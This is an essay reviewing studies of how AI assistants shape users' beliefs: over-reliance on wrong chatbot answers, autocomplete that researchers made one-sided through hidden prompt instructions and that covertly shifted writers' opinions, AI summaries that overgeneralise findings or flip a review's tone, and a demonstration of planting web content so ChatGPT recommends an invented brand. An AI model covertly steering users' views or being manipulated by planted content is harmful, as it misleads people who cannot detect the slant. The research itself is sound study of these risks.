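Confidence may rise because people mistake the assistant's knowledge for their own. The answer is fluent and feels familiar once they have read it, so they feel that they know it. Marcoccia and colleagues connect their result to earlier research on couples and teams, in which people confuse a partner's knowledge with their own. They also cite evidence that searching the internet makes people overrate how well they can explain things.

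A simpler explanation is that participants expected the tool to be right. Someone who thinks a chatbot is right three times out of four, and copies its answer, should report a confidence of about 75 even if she hasn't confused its knowledge with hers. The researchers asked "How confident are you about your answer?", which isn't about whose knowledge the answer came from.

The numbers fit this simpler explanation well. Unpaid participants without the AI were 29.6% confident and 27.6% correct, so on average their confidence nearly matched their accuracy. With the AI they were 75.9% confident and 10.0% correct. That confidence was far too high for this model but would have been about right for a better one. The paper prints sample answers to the same six questions from newer models, and by its answer key GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash each got five right. A participant who had been using one of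 those models at home had good reason to be 76% confident. Nobody told participants that they were consulting a weaker model, or that the researchers had picked questions it would get wrong.

The same expectation explains why participants rarely abstained. Paid participants with the AI reported an average confidence of 73.5, well above the 50% at which answering becomes worthwhile. Answering was sensible by their own estimates, but those estimates were wrong.

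Shaw and Nave's third experiment gave participants feedback, which should correct a mistaken estimate of the assistant's accuracy, but six puzzles are little evidence compared with months of ordinary use. Suppose a participant remembers 20 earlier chatbot answers, 18 of them right. If she then sees three right and three wrong, her total is 21 right out of 26, and she may still think the next answer has about an 81% chance of being right. Her estimate would be better if she gave the recent puzzles more weight, since they are more like the next one than her earlier questions were.

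Two results are harder to explain by expectation alone. When money was at stake, people consulted the film assistant less. Someone who simply believed it would have had more reason to ask, so some participants probably had doubts they hadn't bothered to act on when no money was at stake. Others may have worried that using the AI would lose them the payment. In the puzzle experiment, payment and feedback led people to reject more wrong answers but accept slightly more correct ones. If they had only lowered their opinion of the assistant, they would have rejected more of both. They seem to have started working on the puzzles themselves, which they could have done from the beginning.

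Participants probably expected the assistant to be right, so checking seemed unnecessary. The higher confidence shows that people became surer of an answer because the assistant had supplied it, but it doesn't show that they thought they had known it themselves. To test whether they did, researchers could take the assistant away after the quiz and have everyone bet on how many similar questions they could answer alone. If people who had used the AI bet on a higher number than people who hadn't, their opinion of the tool couldn't explain the difference.

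According to *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (2026), people often take success in one task as evidence of broader competence. This inference is fairly reliable for other people, whose abilities tend to carry over from one task to another, but less reliable for language models. A model may write an excellent cover letter and then invent the colour of a football shirt.

In their third experiment, Shaw and Nave collected participants' confidence ratings for each puzzle and found no significant difference between puzzles where the assistant was set to be right and those where it was set to be wrong. More confident answers were somewhat more likely to be correct, but users couldn't rely on their own doubt to identify which answers to check.

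These experiments provide less evidence about whether people notice the influence. Participants knew they had read an AI's answer, but neither team asked them what they would have answered without it, or whether they thought it had changed their minds. Someone who would have remembered the white uniform, but read "blue" first, may never have realized that she would have answered differently on her own.

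### Rejecting correct answers

In the puzzle experiments, people also rejected between 7% and 33% of the correct answers they saw. The 33% figure comes from the group with 30 seconds per puzzle, and some of those people may have run out of time.

These rates leave out cases where people didn't consult the assistant. In the first experiment, participants gave wrong answers to 29 of every 100 puzzles for which the assistant was set to be right. They had rejected its correct answer in about four of those cases and hadn't consulted it in the other 25. In the second experiment, 170 of the 485 participants used the assistant once or not at all. Avoiding it was reasonable there, because it was wrong about half the time and people could do nearly as well alone. But someone who avoided a highly accurate assistant would lose far more, and a table that counts only accepted and rejected answers wouldn't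 show that loss.

Other research has found people too reluctant to take advice. Marcoccia and colleagues cite a review of advice-taking in which people typically moved only about a third of the way towards an adviser's estimate, though averaging the two estimates would have been more accurate. Shaw and Nave cite a 2015 paper by Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, who found that people often avoid an algorithm after seeing it make a mistake.

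Whether people accept an AI's answer may also depend on what it concludes. *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments* (2025) reports that people wrongly rejected AI judgements that were both confident and accusatory. A false accusation can do serious harm, so people may want more evidence before accepting an accusation than before accepting a trivia answer. It is therefore risky to apply acceptance rates from trivia to decisions about other people.

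### When errors are rare

The puzzle assistant was wrong about half the time, and the film assistant was almost always wrong. Ordinary chatbots do much better on most questions, so neither experiment can show how many wrong answers people accept in everyday use, or whether chatbots make them less accurate overall.

On the puzzles, the assistant's correct answers raised people's accuracy by 25.2 points and its wrong answers lowered it by 14.3. If those effects stayed the same, an assistant would raise people's average score as long as it was right more than about 36% of the time, and one that was right 95% of the time would add about 23 points.

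These effects might change as AI tools become more accurate. Axios' *AI is still getting things wrong, more confidently than ever* (2026) warns that people may then stop checking facts, which would fit the older experiments on automation complacency. But the over-reliance rate, the share of wrong answers people accept, can rise while the total number of errors they accept falls. A user who accepts 80% of the wrong answers from an assistant that errs half the time accepts 40 errors per 100 answers. If the assistant errs 5% of the time and she accepts everything, she accepts five. She is better off overall, but she no longer catches any errors, which could harm her if one of the five concerns her medication.

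The kinds of errors planted were also unusual. In the puzzles, each wrong answer was the one people were already inclined to give, which made it hard to catch. The film answers were hard to check from memory, although a web search might have exposed some of them. Many everyday errors are easier to spot, such as a summary that contradicts a document the user has just read, but others are harder, such as a plausible citation in an unfamiliar field.

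Marcoccia and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has tested whether abstention falls as far when the AI is usually right. Such a test would need far more than six questions per person. If the assistant erred on 2% of questions, a participant would have to ask 1,000 to see about 20 errors, and the researchers would have to check all 1,000 answers.

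## Writing suggestions that favour one side of an issue

The puzzles and film questions in those experiments had correct answers, so researchers could count how often a chatbot misled people. An essay about the death penalty has no correct answer, and a writing assistant can steer its writer towards one side using only true statements. The writer can't detect this by checking the suggestions for factual errors.

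### How researchers gave autocomplete a lean

An inline suggestion is text that a program proposes at the cursor, usually in grey. When the writer pauses, the program sends what she has written to a language model, which continues it. She can press the tab key to accept the suggestion or keep typing to dismiss it. Gmail and Google Docs offer this feature. A sentence that starts "Social media has" could continue in thousands of ways, but the program usually shows only one, so every suggestion involves a choice made for the writer.

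Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023), in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, made a writing assistant favour one side by adding hidden instructions. Before sending a participant's text to GPT-3, an OpenAI model, the program put a line in front of it asking for an explanation of why social media is good for society, or why it is bad. When a participant argued strongly for the other side, however, the model continued her argument, so the researchers inserted a second instruction just before her latest sentence. With both instructions, 86% of the complete sentences that the model suggested supported the intended side, compared with 62% of the suggestions that only finished a sentence the participant had begun.

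### The social media experiment

The 1,506 participants, all in the United States, replied to a mock Reddit post asking whether social media is good for society. About a third wrote alone, a third received suggestions praising social media, and a third received suggestions criticising it. Another 500 people then judged which side each sentence supported.

People who wrote alone were slightly critical of social media, with 38% of their sentences arguing that it is bad and 28% that it is good. Participants with the favourable assistant were about twice as likely as this group to argue that it is good, and those with the critical assistant were about twice as likely to argue that it is bad.

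Some paid participants probably accepted suggestions just to finish sooner, since the essays of people who took less than 160 seconds leaned furthest towards the assistant's side. But the effect was still about half as large among people who took four to six minutes, and most participants did much of the writing themselves. They wrote 63% of their sentences without any help and accepted only 11.5% whole from the assistant, and one in four accepted no suggestions.

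In a survey after the essay, 35% of participants who had written alone said that social media is good for society, compared with 45% of those who had used the favourable assistant. The favourable assistant moved survey answers by 0.22 standard deviations (a measure of how widely answers spread), and the critical one moved them by 0.19. The effect on the essays was about 0.5 standard deviations, so the assistant changed what people wrote more than the opinions they reported afterwards.

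Jakesch and colleagues also asked whether the suggestions had been "reasonable and balanced", and whether the assistant had "inspired or changed my thinking and argument". The answers depended on whether the suggestions matched the participant's own view:

| | Suggestions matched her view | Suggestions opposed her view |
|---|---|---|
| Said the suggestions weren't balanced | 10% | 30% |
| Said the assistant influenced her | 34% | About 20% |

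People were more likely to notice the slant when they disagreed with it, but even then more than half called the suggestions balanced. They more often said the assistant had influenced them when they agreed with it, perhaps because they had accepted more of its text.

These figures may exaggerate how much people missed. "Reasonable and balanced" combines two judgments, and someone who found one-sided suggestions reasonable might well say yes. Participants also reported their original view only at the end of the study, so the left column may include some people the assistant had persuaded. Some participants may also have been right to deny being influenced. The share of people who approved of social media rose by ten percentage points, so many participants may have given the same survey answer without the assistant's suggestions.

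### Five more topics and a list of arguments

The 2023 experiment covered one topic and couldn't separate the effect of writing with suggestions from the effect of reading new arguments. Sterling Williams-Ceci and colleagues, including Jakesch, addressed both problems in two experiments with 2,582 participants in total, published in *Science Advances* in March 2026 as *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues*.

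In the first experiment that Dolan (2026) describes in *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics*, 1,485 people wrote a short essay on standardized testing in education. One group wrote alone. A second received inline suggestions of about 24 words from GPT-3.5, which the researchers had set up to favour testing. A third read a list of AI-generated arguments for testing before writing without suggestions. Everyone then took a survey that mixed the question about testing with unrelated ones to disguise its purpose.

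Participants answered on a scale from 1 for "no" to 5 for "yes", with 3 for "not sure". The group with inline suggestions was nearly half a point closer to the assistant's position than the group that wrote alone. An average shift of half a point could mean that half of the participants moved one step, or that one in eight moved from "no" to "yes" while the rest did not change. The list of arguments shifted attitudes less.

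The second experiment had 1,097 participants, and the researchers measured their opinions weeks before the essay. Each person wrote about one of four topics, and those with an assistant received suggestions from GPT-4. According to Neuroscience News' *AI Autocomplete Covertly Shifts Human Opinions*, the suggestions leaned liberal on the death penalty and genetically modified organisms, and conservative on fracking and voting rights for people with felony convictions. Participants with an assistant moved from their earlier opinions towards its side, while people who wrote alone did not. Because the suggestions were liberal on some topics and conservative on others, it is unlikely that writing with AI simply makes people more liberal or more conservative. But the suggestions on each topic favoured only one side, so the experiment can't give a flip rate.

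Few participants noticed the bias. According to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*, about three-quarters of those who received suggestions called them reasonable and balanced. Most also disagreed that the assistant had influenced their thinking or argument.

Several press reports add that the suggestions shifted the attitudes even of people who ignored them. In the first experiment, roughly 30% of the participants with the assistant accepted none of its text, and Dolan writes that the shift occurred among them too. But he quotes Williams-Ceci as saying that attitudes shifted "even including participants who did not actually accept the suggestions", which is more ambiguous because it could describe an average over the whole group. If the 30% hadn't moved, the other 70% would have needed to move about 0.7 points to produce the same half-point average, which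 is possible.

### Warnings before and after writing

In the second experiment, the researchers warned some participants about the assistant's bias before they wrote and told others about it immediately afterwards. Neither measure reduced the shift. Williams-Ceci had expected the warnings to work, because similar ones have helped people resist misinformation.

Accounts of the warning differ. Mor Naaman, the study's senior author, says the team told people to be careful because the AI would be biased. Science News compares the warning to "ChatGPT can make mistakes", and Scientific American's *AI autocomplete doesn’t just change how you write* says it was about misinformation. The difference matters because a general reminder that AI makes mistakes is much easier to ignore than a statement that this assistant is biased against the death penalty.

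The experiment may also have been too small to detect a modest benefit from warnings. If the researchers divided participants evenly between writing alone, using the assistant without a warning, and using it with a warning before or after, each group had about 275 people. At that size, a warning that cut a half-point shift to 0.4 could easily appear to have no effect, though the experiment should have detected one that removed most of the shift.

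Warning writers about bias may have failed partly because it doesn't give them much to do. They can look for false statements and reject them, but a suggestion that the death penalty violates the Eighth Amendment, the US ban on cruel and unusual punishment, is a familiar legal argument that a writer may accept even after careful thought. To correct for the bias, the writer would have to think of arguments the assistant never suggested. Similarly, training helped Skitka's students reject some of their flight aid's wrong instructions but didn't help them notice events the aid had missed.

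Another possible reason is that people thought the warning didn't apply to them. Most participants saw the suggestions as balanced, and a person who believes she accepted only what she agreed with may see nothing to correct. Williams-Ceci suggests that warnings might have to appear beside the suggestions while people write. (Later sections discuss labels on sponsored recommendations and other remedies.)

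### What writers do with a suggestion

In *Reactive Writers*, Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues (2026) looked at how this influence arises during writing. They interviewed 19 people who had just written about social media with a biased assistant, replaying each session and asking what the writer had been thinking at each point. They also analysed 1,291 sessions from the 2023 experiment.

Many interviewees had begun with ideas of their own, such as friends made during the pandemic. When they paused to think, a finished sentence appeared, and they started asking whether they agreed with it instead of what they thought themselves. If they more or less agreed, they often kept the sentence, then reworded it or added an example from their own lives. One participant had planned to write mostly about the benefits of social media but accepted several suggested criticisms because they "weren't wrong".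 Another said they wouldn't have thought of misinformation or hate speech without the suggestions.

They still felt in control because they could reject or edit any suggestion. One person denied being influenced because "in the end I chose not to use some of its suggestions". But rejecting some suggestions doesn't show that the others had no effect, and none of the writers could choose which ideas the assistant put forward, just as the traveller couldn't choose whether her agent showed her the Garden.

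The session logs fit this account. The critical assistant often mentioned addiction, bullying and loneliness, and people using it wrote more about those subjects than people writing alone. Those with the favourable assistant wrote more about staying in touch with friends and with people around the world. The researchers assigned the assistants at random, so the assistants must have caused most of this difference.

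Bhat and colleagues also report that participants who saw at least one suggestion on a topic had about four times the odds of including that topic in their essay, and 1.65 times the odds of writing about it in their own words. These figures are weaker evidence of influence because suggestions continue what a person has already written. Someone who was writing about bullying would have received more suggestions about bullying, so some of the association reflects the writer's effect on the suggestions.

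### Do people come to believe what they write?

Williams-Ceci and her colleagues suspect that the assistant changes attitudes by changing what people write. Psychologists have long known that getting someone to argue for a position can move her towards it, and have several explanations. Under cognitive dissonance, she feels uncomfortable about having written something she doesn't quite believe, and adjusts her opinion to match. Under self-perception, she infers what she thinks partly from what she wrote, as a stranger would. A third explanation, biased scanning, is that writing for one side brings its arguments to mind, so they come up more easily when she answers the survey.

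The best evidence for these explanations is that the inline suggestions had a stronger effect than the list of the same arguments read before writing. If the arguments alone had changed people's minds, the two should have worked about equally well. According to the abstract, easier access to the biased information doesn't fully explain the influence. Neuroscience News goes much further in its commentary, claiming that the brain takes in an accepted suggestion as its "own original thought", which neither experiment tested.

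Suggestions at the cursor are also harder to avoid than a list, which people can skim. In the 2023 sessions, suggestions were on screen for about 110 seconds of the roughly four minutes people spent on an essay, and Bhat and colleagues estimate that people spent at least 37 seconds of that on-screen time evaluating them. Inline suggestions also arrive one at a time and fit the sentence the writer is working on. They might persuade her more because she reads them more closely, or because they answer the point she is making. If people who accepted none of the text really did shift their views, close reading could explain that more easily than the idea that they came to believe words they had accepted. The suggestions may still have influenced what those people wrote themselves, though.

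The failure of the debriefing is also hard to explain by self-perception. A writer who learns that a biased program helped produce her essay has less reason to infer her own opinion from it, so her attitude should move back. The shift would persist, though, if she believed, as most participants did, that the program hadn't influenced her.

Williams-Ceci says the experiments weren't designed to identify the mechanism. A replay like the one in the interviews could help. Researchers could show an observer a recording of a writer's session and pay the observer to judge each suggestion. If the writer's attitude shifted more than the observer's, close reading of the suggestions couldn't be the whole explanation.

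### Suggestions that change style

Suggestions can change what people write even when nobody designs them to favour an opinion. Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha (2024), in *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances*, asked 60 people in India and 58 in the United States to write four short texts in English: one each about a favourite food, celebrity and festival, and an email asking a boss for two weeks' leave. About half received inline suggestions of up to ten words from GPT-4o. The researchers told the model the topic but didn't ask it to favour any culture.

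The model still favoured one side. Its first suggestion for a favourite food was always pizza or sushi, and its first suggestion for a festival was always Christmas. Participants accepted only about 12% of all suggestions, yet accepted text made up roughly half of the Indian participants' essays and 42% of the Americans'.

Indian and American essays became more alike when people wrote with AI suggestions. Their average similarity rose from 0.48 to 0.54, on a scale where identical texts score 1. The researchers also trained a simple program to tell which country a writer came from. It was right for 90.6% of essays written without AI and 83.5% of those written with it. For the leave emails, which contain few obvious cultural references, its accuracy fell from 82.9% to 60%. Always guessing "Indian" would have been nearly as accurate, because Indians made up 55% of the people writing with AI.

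The Indian essays lost detail when participants used AI suggestions. A participant writing alone about Diwali, the Hindu festival of lights, mentioned worshipping the goddess Laxmi with the family and lighting the house with earthen lamps. One who used suggestions also mentioned lamps and fireworks, but accepted phrases about "family gatherings and joyous celebrations" that would suit almost any holiday. When describing biryani, a spiced rice dish, a participant writing alone named the regional style and the nutmeg in it, while one with AI praised its "rich flavors and spices". Grammar correction can't explain much of the convergence, since errors fell by a similar amount in both countries.

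It is less clear that the Indian participants were moving towards American writing in particular. Suggestions also made Americans write more like one another, so both groups may have been moving towards the model's own style, which is closer to American writing. Agarwal and colleagues found that AI moved Indian essays towards unassisted American ones more than it moved American essays towards unassisted Indian ones, but both effects were small. Their statistical tests also treated thousands of pairs of essays as separate observations, although only 118 people had written them, which makes the results look more certain than they are.

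The experiment also does not show that suggestions changed what people liked. Three of the 36 Indians who had AI suggestions named sushi as their favourite food, compared with none of the 24 who did not, but this difference could easily be due to chance. The share who wrote about Christmas hardly differed between the two groups.

How far styles converge also depends on the model. *When Stereotypes GTG*, a 2024 paper on gender bias in predictive text, cites research in which essays became more or less alike depending on how varied the suggestions were. *How AI Writing Assistance Distorts Perceptions of AI Users and Their Opinions* (2026) examines how AI help changes readers' impressions of a writer and her views. Agarwal and colleagues didn't ask their participants whether they had noticed a change in their writing. Someone who rereads her Diwali essay will probably find nothing false in it,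 and may not remember the detail she would otherwise have included.

### Older models, deliberate bias and a single session

The experiments on opinions used GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which are now several generations old. Newer models write better and may more reliably follow an instruction to favour one side, which could strengthen the effect. But they might also refuse the instruction or mention the other side unprompted.

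The deliberate bias is a bigger obstacle to applying the results to ordinary autocomplete. Jakesch and colleagues chose a strong bias to find out what such a tool could do, and they had to repeat their instruction to stop GPT-3 from following the writer's own argument. An assistant without hidden instructions might mostly help people say more of what they already think. That could still make them surer of their views, but it wouldn't push everybody towards the same side. A company or government that wanted to push people towards one side could add such instructions as easily as the researchers did.

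Participants in Jakesch and colleagues' experiment used the assistant for one short essay and answered the survey soon afterwards. The researchers thought that the change in opinions was probably temporary. People who use autocomplete every day might experience many small shifts in opinion that add up, or they might learn to ignore the suggestions. An experiment would have to follow them for months to find out.

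Naaman points out that Gmail now offers to write entire emails. A finished draft that people skim and send might change their opinions less than inline suggestions did, if they are influenced mainly by working an argument into their own prose. But it could change their opinions more if exposure to the arguments matters more, because a full draft contains more of the assistant's case and leaves less room for the writer's own.

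## AI summaries and what readers take from a text

People who read an AI summary usually haven't read the original, so they can't compare the two the way someone writing with autocomplete can compare each suggestion with what she was about to write. Readers may not even have asked for a summary, since Google now puts one, called an AI Overview, above the results of many searches.

### From a cautious result to a general claim

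Suppose researchers give 48 people over 65 with mild insomnia either cherry juice or a similar-tasting drink every evening for two weeks. The juice drinkers sleep 19 minutes longer on average, with a 95% confidence interval of 1 to 37 minutes. The researchers conclude that cherry juice may slightly extend sleep in older adults with mild insomnia, and they call for a larger trial. Another team then runs one with 300 people and finds no difference.

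A 30-year-old types "does cherry juice help you sleep" into a search engine. Above the results she reads: "Yes, cherry juice helps you sleep longer. In a clinical trial, people who drank it slept 19 minutes more per night."

An AI search tool produces such an answer by retrieving a few pages and having a language model summarize them. Here it retrieved a press release about the small trial and two health blogs that repeated it. It missed the larger trial, whose technical title uses the cherry's Latin name. From the press release, the model kept the 19-minute figure but left out the confidence interval, the participants' ages and their insomnia. It also changed "may slightly extend" to "helps" and applied a result from 48 people to anyone who drinks the juice.

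The summary's second sentence is accurate, and the only problem with the first is that it is broader than the evidence. If the user opened the press release, she would learn that everyone in the trial was over 65, but she still wouldn't learn about the larger trial.

### How often people open the original

Pew Research Center's *Google users are less likely to click on links*, published in July 2025, draws on the browsing records of 900 US adults. They made 68,879 different Google searches in March of that year, and about 18% of these produced an AI summary, typically 67 words long. People clicked on an ordinary search result in 8% of visits to pages with a summary, compared with 15% of visits to pages without one. They clicked on a source cited in the summary in only 1% of visits.

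The summaries cited much the same sites as the standard results. Wikipedia, YouTube and Reddit made up 15% of the sources in summaries and 17% of those in standard results, but government sites were more common in the summaries (6% compared with 2%).

These figures don't show that the summaries caused people to click less. Google shows summaries mostly for questions and longer queries, and someone who asks how many grams are in an ounce may not need to click on anything. Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues (2026) reanalyzed the same data in *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages*, adjusting for the length and form of each query and for differences in how much people click. People still clicked less when a summary appeared, though the gap was smaller for longer queries. The Pew researchers had to rerun the searches in April to see which ones produced a summary, so they probably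 put some in the wrong group. Random mistakes like these would make the gap look smaller than it was.

Agarwal and Sen (2026), in *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic*, tested the cause directly. In January and February 2026, 1,065 people in the United States installed an extension in their Chrome browser for two weeks. For 374 of them, chosen at random, the extension deleted every AI Overview and moved the other results up to fill the space. For another 396 it changed nothing. (The rest had to use Google's conversational AI Mode, and so many dropped out that Agarwal and Sen treat their results as exploratory.) The experiment's figures in this table cover only searches for which Google had an Overview to show:

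| | With AI summary | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Pew Research Center: visits with a click on a search result | 8% | 15% |
| Pew Research Center: visits after which the person stopped browsing | 26% | 16% |
| Agarwal and Sen: clicks to outside sites per search | 0.38 | 0.61 |
| Agarwal and Sen: searches with no such click | 72% | 54% |

The Overviews therefore cut clicks by about 38%. On searches that produced no Overview, the two groups clicked about equally often, as expected if the extension had no other effect. In a later article, Agarwal and Sen report a 39.8% reduction and say that links inside the Overviews accounted for only about 8% of all clicks.

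Google disputes that the summaries reduce visits to websites, which Thubron, in *Google's AI Overviews cut link clicks by almost 50%*, describes as its long-standing position. According to Particle.news' *Google AI Overviews Halve Clicks as Google and Pew Disagree on Impact*, Google called Pew's method unrepresentative and said that it still sends websites billions of clicks a day, which could be true even after a large fall in clicks.

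A better argument for Google is that people may search more. The trade report *Google’s AI Overviews are hurting clicks* (2025) quotes its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, as saying that AI Overviews were increasing queries of the types that show them by over 10%. But if each of those searches brings 38% fewer clicks, websites would still get about 32% fewer clicks with 10% more searches. Searches would have to rise by about 60% to make up the loss. Agarwal and Sen found no change in how often people searched, although two weeks may be too short for habits to change. Their participants were active desktop users recruited through a paid survey site, so they are no more representative than Pew's panel.

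Participants found searching about as easy, and the results about as good, with the Overviews as without them. That doesn't show whether they ended up with accurate answers.

### Overgeneralised science and misreported news

The cherry juice summary is invented, but real summaries often overstate findings in the same way. *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research* (Peters and Chin-Yee, 2025) compared 4,900 summaries by ten language models with the original scientific texts. Most of the models produced summaries with broader conclusions than the originals, even when told to be accurate. DeepSeek, ChatGPT-4o and LLaMA 3.3 70B did so in 26% to 73% of cases.

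Newer models tended to do worse than older ones. This may be because developers train models partly on people's ratings of their answers, and people may prefer plain answers to hedged ones. Companies have since replaced the models in the study, and the trend covers too short a period to show whether the replacements do better.

How much an overgeneralisation misleads depends on the reader. A sleep researcher who reads that cherry juice helps you sleep will assume that somebody tested it on a particular group for a particular time. A patient may take the sentence as advice, and has less reason to open the paper, where she would find those limits.

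*News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025) found at least one significant issue in 45% of more than 3,000 AI answers to questions about the news. The European Broadcasting Union, an association of public broadcasters, ran the study with the BBC and 21 other organisations in 18 countries. Their journalists questioned ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity and judged the answers. Sourcing problems were the most common (31%), such as attributing a false claim to a news outlet that never made it. According to the Sofia Globe's *Study*, 20% of the answers had major accuracy problems, including invented details and outdated information.

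Gemini accounts for much of the total. It had significant issues in 76% of its answers, so if each assistant supplied a quarter of the answers, the other three averaged about 35%. The journalists also had some reason to judge harshly, since assistants compete with their employers for readers. An answer with correct facts can still have a significant issue if it gives no source, though readers can see that the source is missing.

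The assistants' performance seems to have improved before the audit. ASIS International reports that the share of answers with significant issues fell from 51% in a February 2025 BBC study to 37%. The new audit's overall figure was 45%, so the 37% presumably covers only answers comparable with the earlier study. The journalists assessed the answers in June and July 2025, and all four assistants have changed since then.

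A companion BBC/EBU toolkit lists an over-confident tone as a failure. The cherry juice result had a similar problem once "may" was dropped, and a reader can't detect this without knowing how sure the original source was.

### Changing the tone of a product review

*Quantifying Cognitive Bias Induction in LLM-Generated Content* (Alessa, Somane and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a summary's tone affects what people buy. The researchers had language models summarize product reviews and selected positive summaries of neutral or negative reviews. Seventy people then read either original reviews or summaries for products such as headsets, headlamps and radios. They said they would buy the product 84% of the time after reading a summary and 52% of the time after reading an original review. They were also willing to pay 4.5% more after reading a summary.

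The paper and *How Much Does Chatbot Bias Influence Users?*, a press account from the researchers' university, UC San Diego, both describe people as 32% more likely to buy after reading a summary. The difference is actually 32 percentage points (84% versus 52%), which makes a purchase 62% more likely. Nobody spent their own money, which may be why more than half would have bought a product with a neutral or negative review.

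The university's account doesn't mention asking participants whether they noticed the change in tone. Someone who saw only the summary couldn't have noticed it, because an enthusiastic summary looks the same whether the original review was enthusiastic or lukewarm.

The experiment shows what can happen when a summary badly misrepresents a review. It doesn't show that AI summaries make people buy more in general, because the researchers chose the most extreme changes. In *How Much Content Do LLMs Generate That Induces Cognitive Bias in Users?* (2025), an earlier version of the paper, about 4% of review summaries turned a neutral or negative review positive. Even if each of those raised the chance of a purchase by 32 percentage points, they would add only about 1.3 purchases per 100 summaries. The models more often turned a positive review neutral. Three did this in 6% to 7% of cases and the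 fourth in 21%. These changes might reduce purchases by more than the others increase them.

It is also uncertain how often the tone really changed. Alessa and colleagues used another language model, GPT-4o-mini, to label each review and summary as positive, neutral or negative. They told the paper's referees that its labels matched buyers' star ratings for 92% of reviews. If it were equally accurate on summaries and its mistakes were independent, it would get both labels right only about 85% of the time. Mislabelling alone could then make up to 15% of summaries appear to have changed tone, which is close to the measured rate for three of the four original models (14.5% to 16%). Its mistakes probably aren't independent, though, because a mixed review and its summary are hard to label for the same reason. Two newer models that the team added later had rates of about 27%, which is too high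 for mislabelling to explain fully.

The models also tended to favour the beginning of a text. The published paper reports this in about 10% of cases, based on a somewhat arbitrary cut-off for how much more a summary resembles the opening than the middle. Favouring the beginning may be sensible for a news story, which normally starts with the most important facts. It is riskier for a review that begins with praise and ends by saying that the radio stopped working, or for a scientific paper that discusses its limitations near the end.

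### Planting text for AI tools to find

The pages that an AI search tool retrieves may come from people who want to influence its answer. Marketplace, a US business news programme, reported in October 2026 that a researcher had invented a deodorant brand and got ChatGPT to recommend it over real products. One deliberate demonstration can't show how common such manipulation is. (Assistants that a seller pays to recommend its products are a separate problem, which the next section covers.)

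AI summaries may make fake reviews, an older form of manipulation, more effective. Zhai and Ching (2026) argue that these summaries give fake reviews too much weight, because summarizing tools look for themes that many reviews share, and fake reviews resemble one another more than genuine ones do. Suppose a radio has 100 reviews, of which 20 are fake. No more than ten of the 80 genuine reviews mention any one feature, while all 20 fake ones praise the battery. A tool that puts the most common theme first will start its summary with the battery.

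A shopper who reads 20 reviews that sound alike might become suspicious. A summary replaces them with a phrase such as "customers praise the battery life", which gives her no reason for suspicion. Outsiders can't be sure which reviews are fake, so Zhai and Ching tested their argument on Amazon's own summaries by looking at products less likely to have fake reviews, such as those that Amazon sells itself.

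### Why omissions are hard to notice

Errors in a summary are easier to catch than omissions because the reader can see the false claim. She may already know it is wrong, or she can look it up, though people often accept errors anyway, as the film quiz showed. A 67-word summary contains perhaps four claims, so checking them all might take a few minutes. To find what the summary omits, she has to read the original, and even that won't reveal a study that the search tool never retrieved.

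She also can't treat an omission as a warning sign, because every summary leaves out nearly everything. A 67-word summary of a 1,000-word article is 93% shorter, and most of the cuts do no harm. In the cherry juice summary, for example, the missing ages look no different from the missing brand of juice.

Agarwal and Sen's experiment offers some indirect evidence. Over 95% of participants in both groups said afterwards that they had noticed no change to their search pages or weren't sure. The researchers read the comments of those who weren't sure and found that none had worked out what the extension did. So people whose Overviews had vanished opened markedly more pages without realizing why.

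This is weaker evidence than it might seem, because the missing item was a box on a screen, not a qualification in a text, and a page without the box looked normal, since more than half of searches had no Overview. But a missing qualification may be hard to notice for the same reason. Many true sentences need no qualification, so a sentence that has lost one doesn't look incomplete.

Some of the most useful qualifications are short. If the summary had described the evidence as "a small trial of older adults" instead of "a clinical trial", the 30-year-old would have known that the result might not apply to her and could have decided whether to read more.

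### What readers gain from summaries

Summaries can also lead people to subjects they would otherwise have missed. *Breaking News Out of the Filter Bubble* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2026) analysed an experiment with 37,561 people who searched *The Washington Post*'s website in October and November 2024. Everyone saw ordinary search results. For about 29%, picked at random, an AI answer citing up to five *Post* articles also appeared above the results.

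Readers with AI answers saw a wider range of topics. The effective number of topics, which is the number of equally read topics that would give the same breadth of reading, rose from 4.58 to 5.55. Readers also had more topics in common. The share who saw anything about the most widely read topics rose from 37% to 55%, which matters to people who worry that personalised news leaves the public with nothing to discuss together.

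Both results depend on counting an AI answer as read once it appeared on the reader's screen. When the researchers counted only the articles people opened, individual readers with AI answers did not cover a statistically significantly wider range of topics, and 35% of those with AI answers read about the most popular topics, compared with 37% of those without. The researchers also inferred each answer's topics from the articles it cited, so they know roughly what the answers were about but not which of the articles' claims they included. They warn that summaries may omit qualifications or hide disagreement.

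With the AI answers, each reader opened about 6% more newspaper articles overall. People opened 18% fewer articles per search but searched 29% more often. Google's users didn't search more in Agarwal and Sen's experiment. The *Post*'s search tool covers only the newspaper's own archive, and a reader who has just learned about one story there may search for another.

People often don't read the originals even without an AI summary, so careful reading is also the wrong comparison for summaries. Agarwal and Sen's participants opened no outside page in 54 of every 100 searches where an Overview would have appeared but the extension had removed it. With the Overview, the figure was 72. If Overviews never prompt a click that wouldn't otherwise have happened, then in 28 of 100 such searches people click either way, in 18 the Overview replaces a visit to a website, and in 54 people would have seen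 only titles and short extracts without it. In those 54, they may well learn more from a 67-word summary than they would have without it.

People who write headlines and summaries also choose what to include, and any newspaper could run the headline "Cherry juice helps you sleep, study finds." One of the referees of Alessa and colleagues' paper objected on these grounds that a shift in tone or emphasis might be reasonable editorial judgement, and that nobody could tell whether the models were worse than people without human summaries for comparison. Alessa and colleagues replied that a summary of a review should keep the reviewer's opinion, and that companies use models to summarize more text than people feasibly could. The first reply is a good one, since a sentence praising a radio is a poor summary of a review by a buyer who disliked it. The second is true, but most shoppers would otherwise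 read three or four reviews out of hundreds, and those may give a worse picture than an AI summary of them all.

A page of search results does have one advantage over a single summary. Different people wrote the titles, so a reader can sometimes see that the sources disagree without opening them. A newspaper report headed "Cherry juice no help for insomnia, larger trial finds" might have been the sixth result on the 30-year-old's page. She would have seen it if she had scrolled down, but she already had an answer from the summary.

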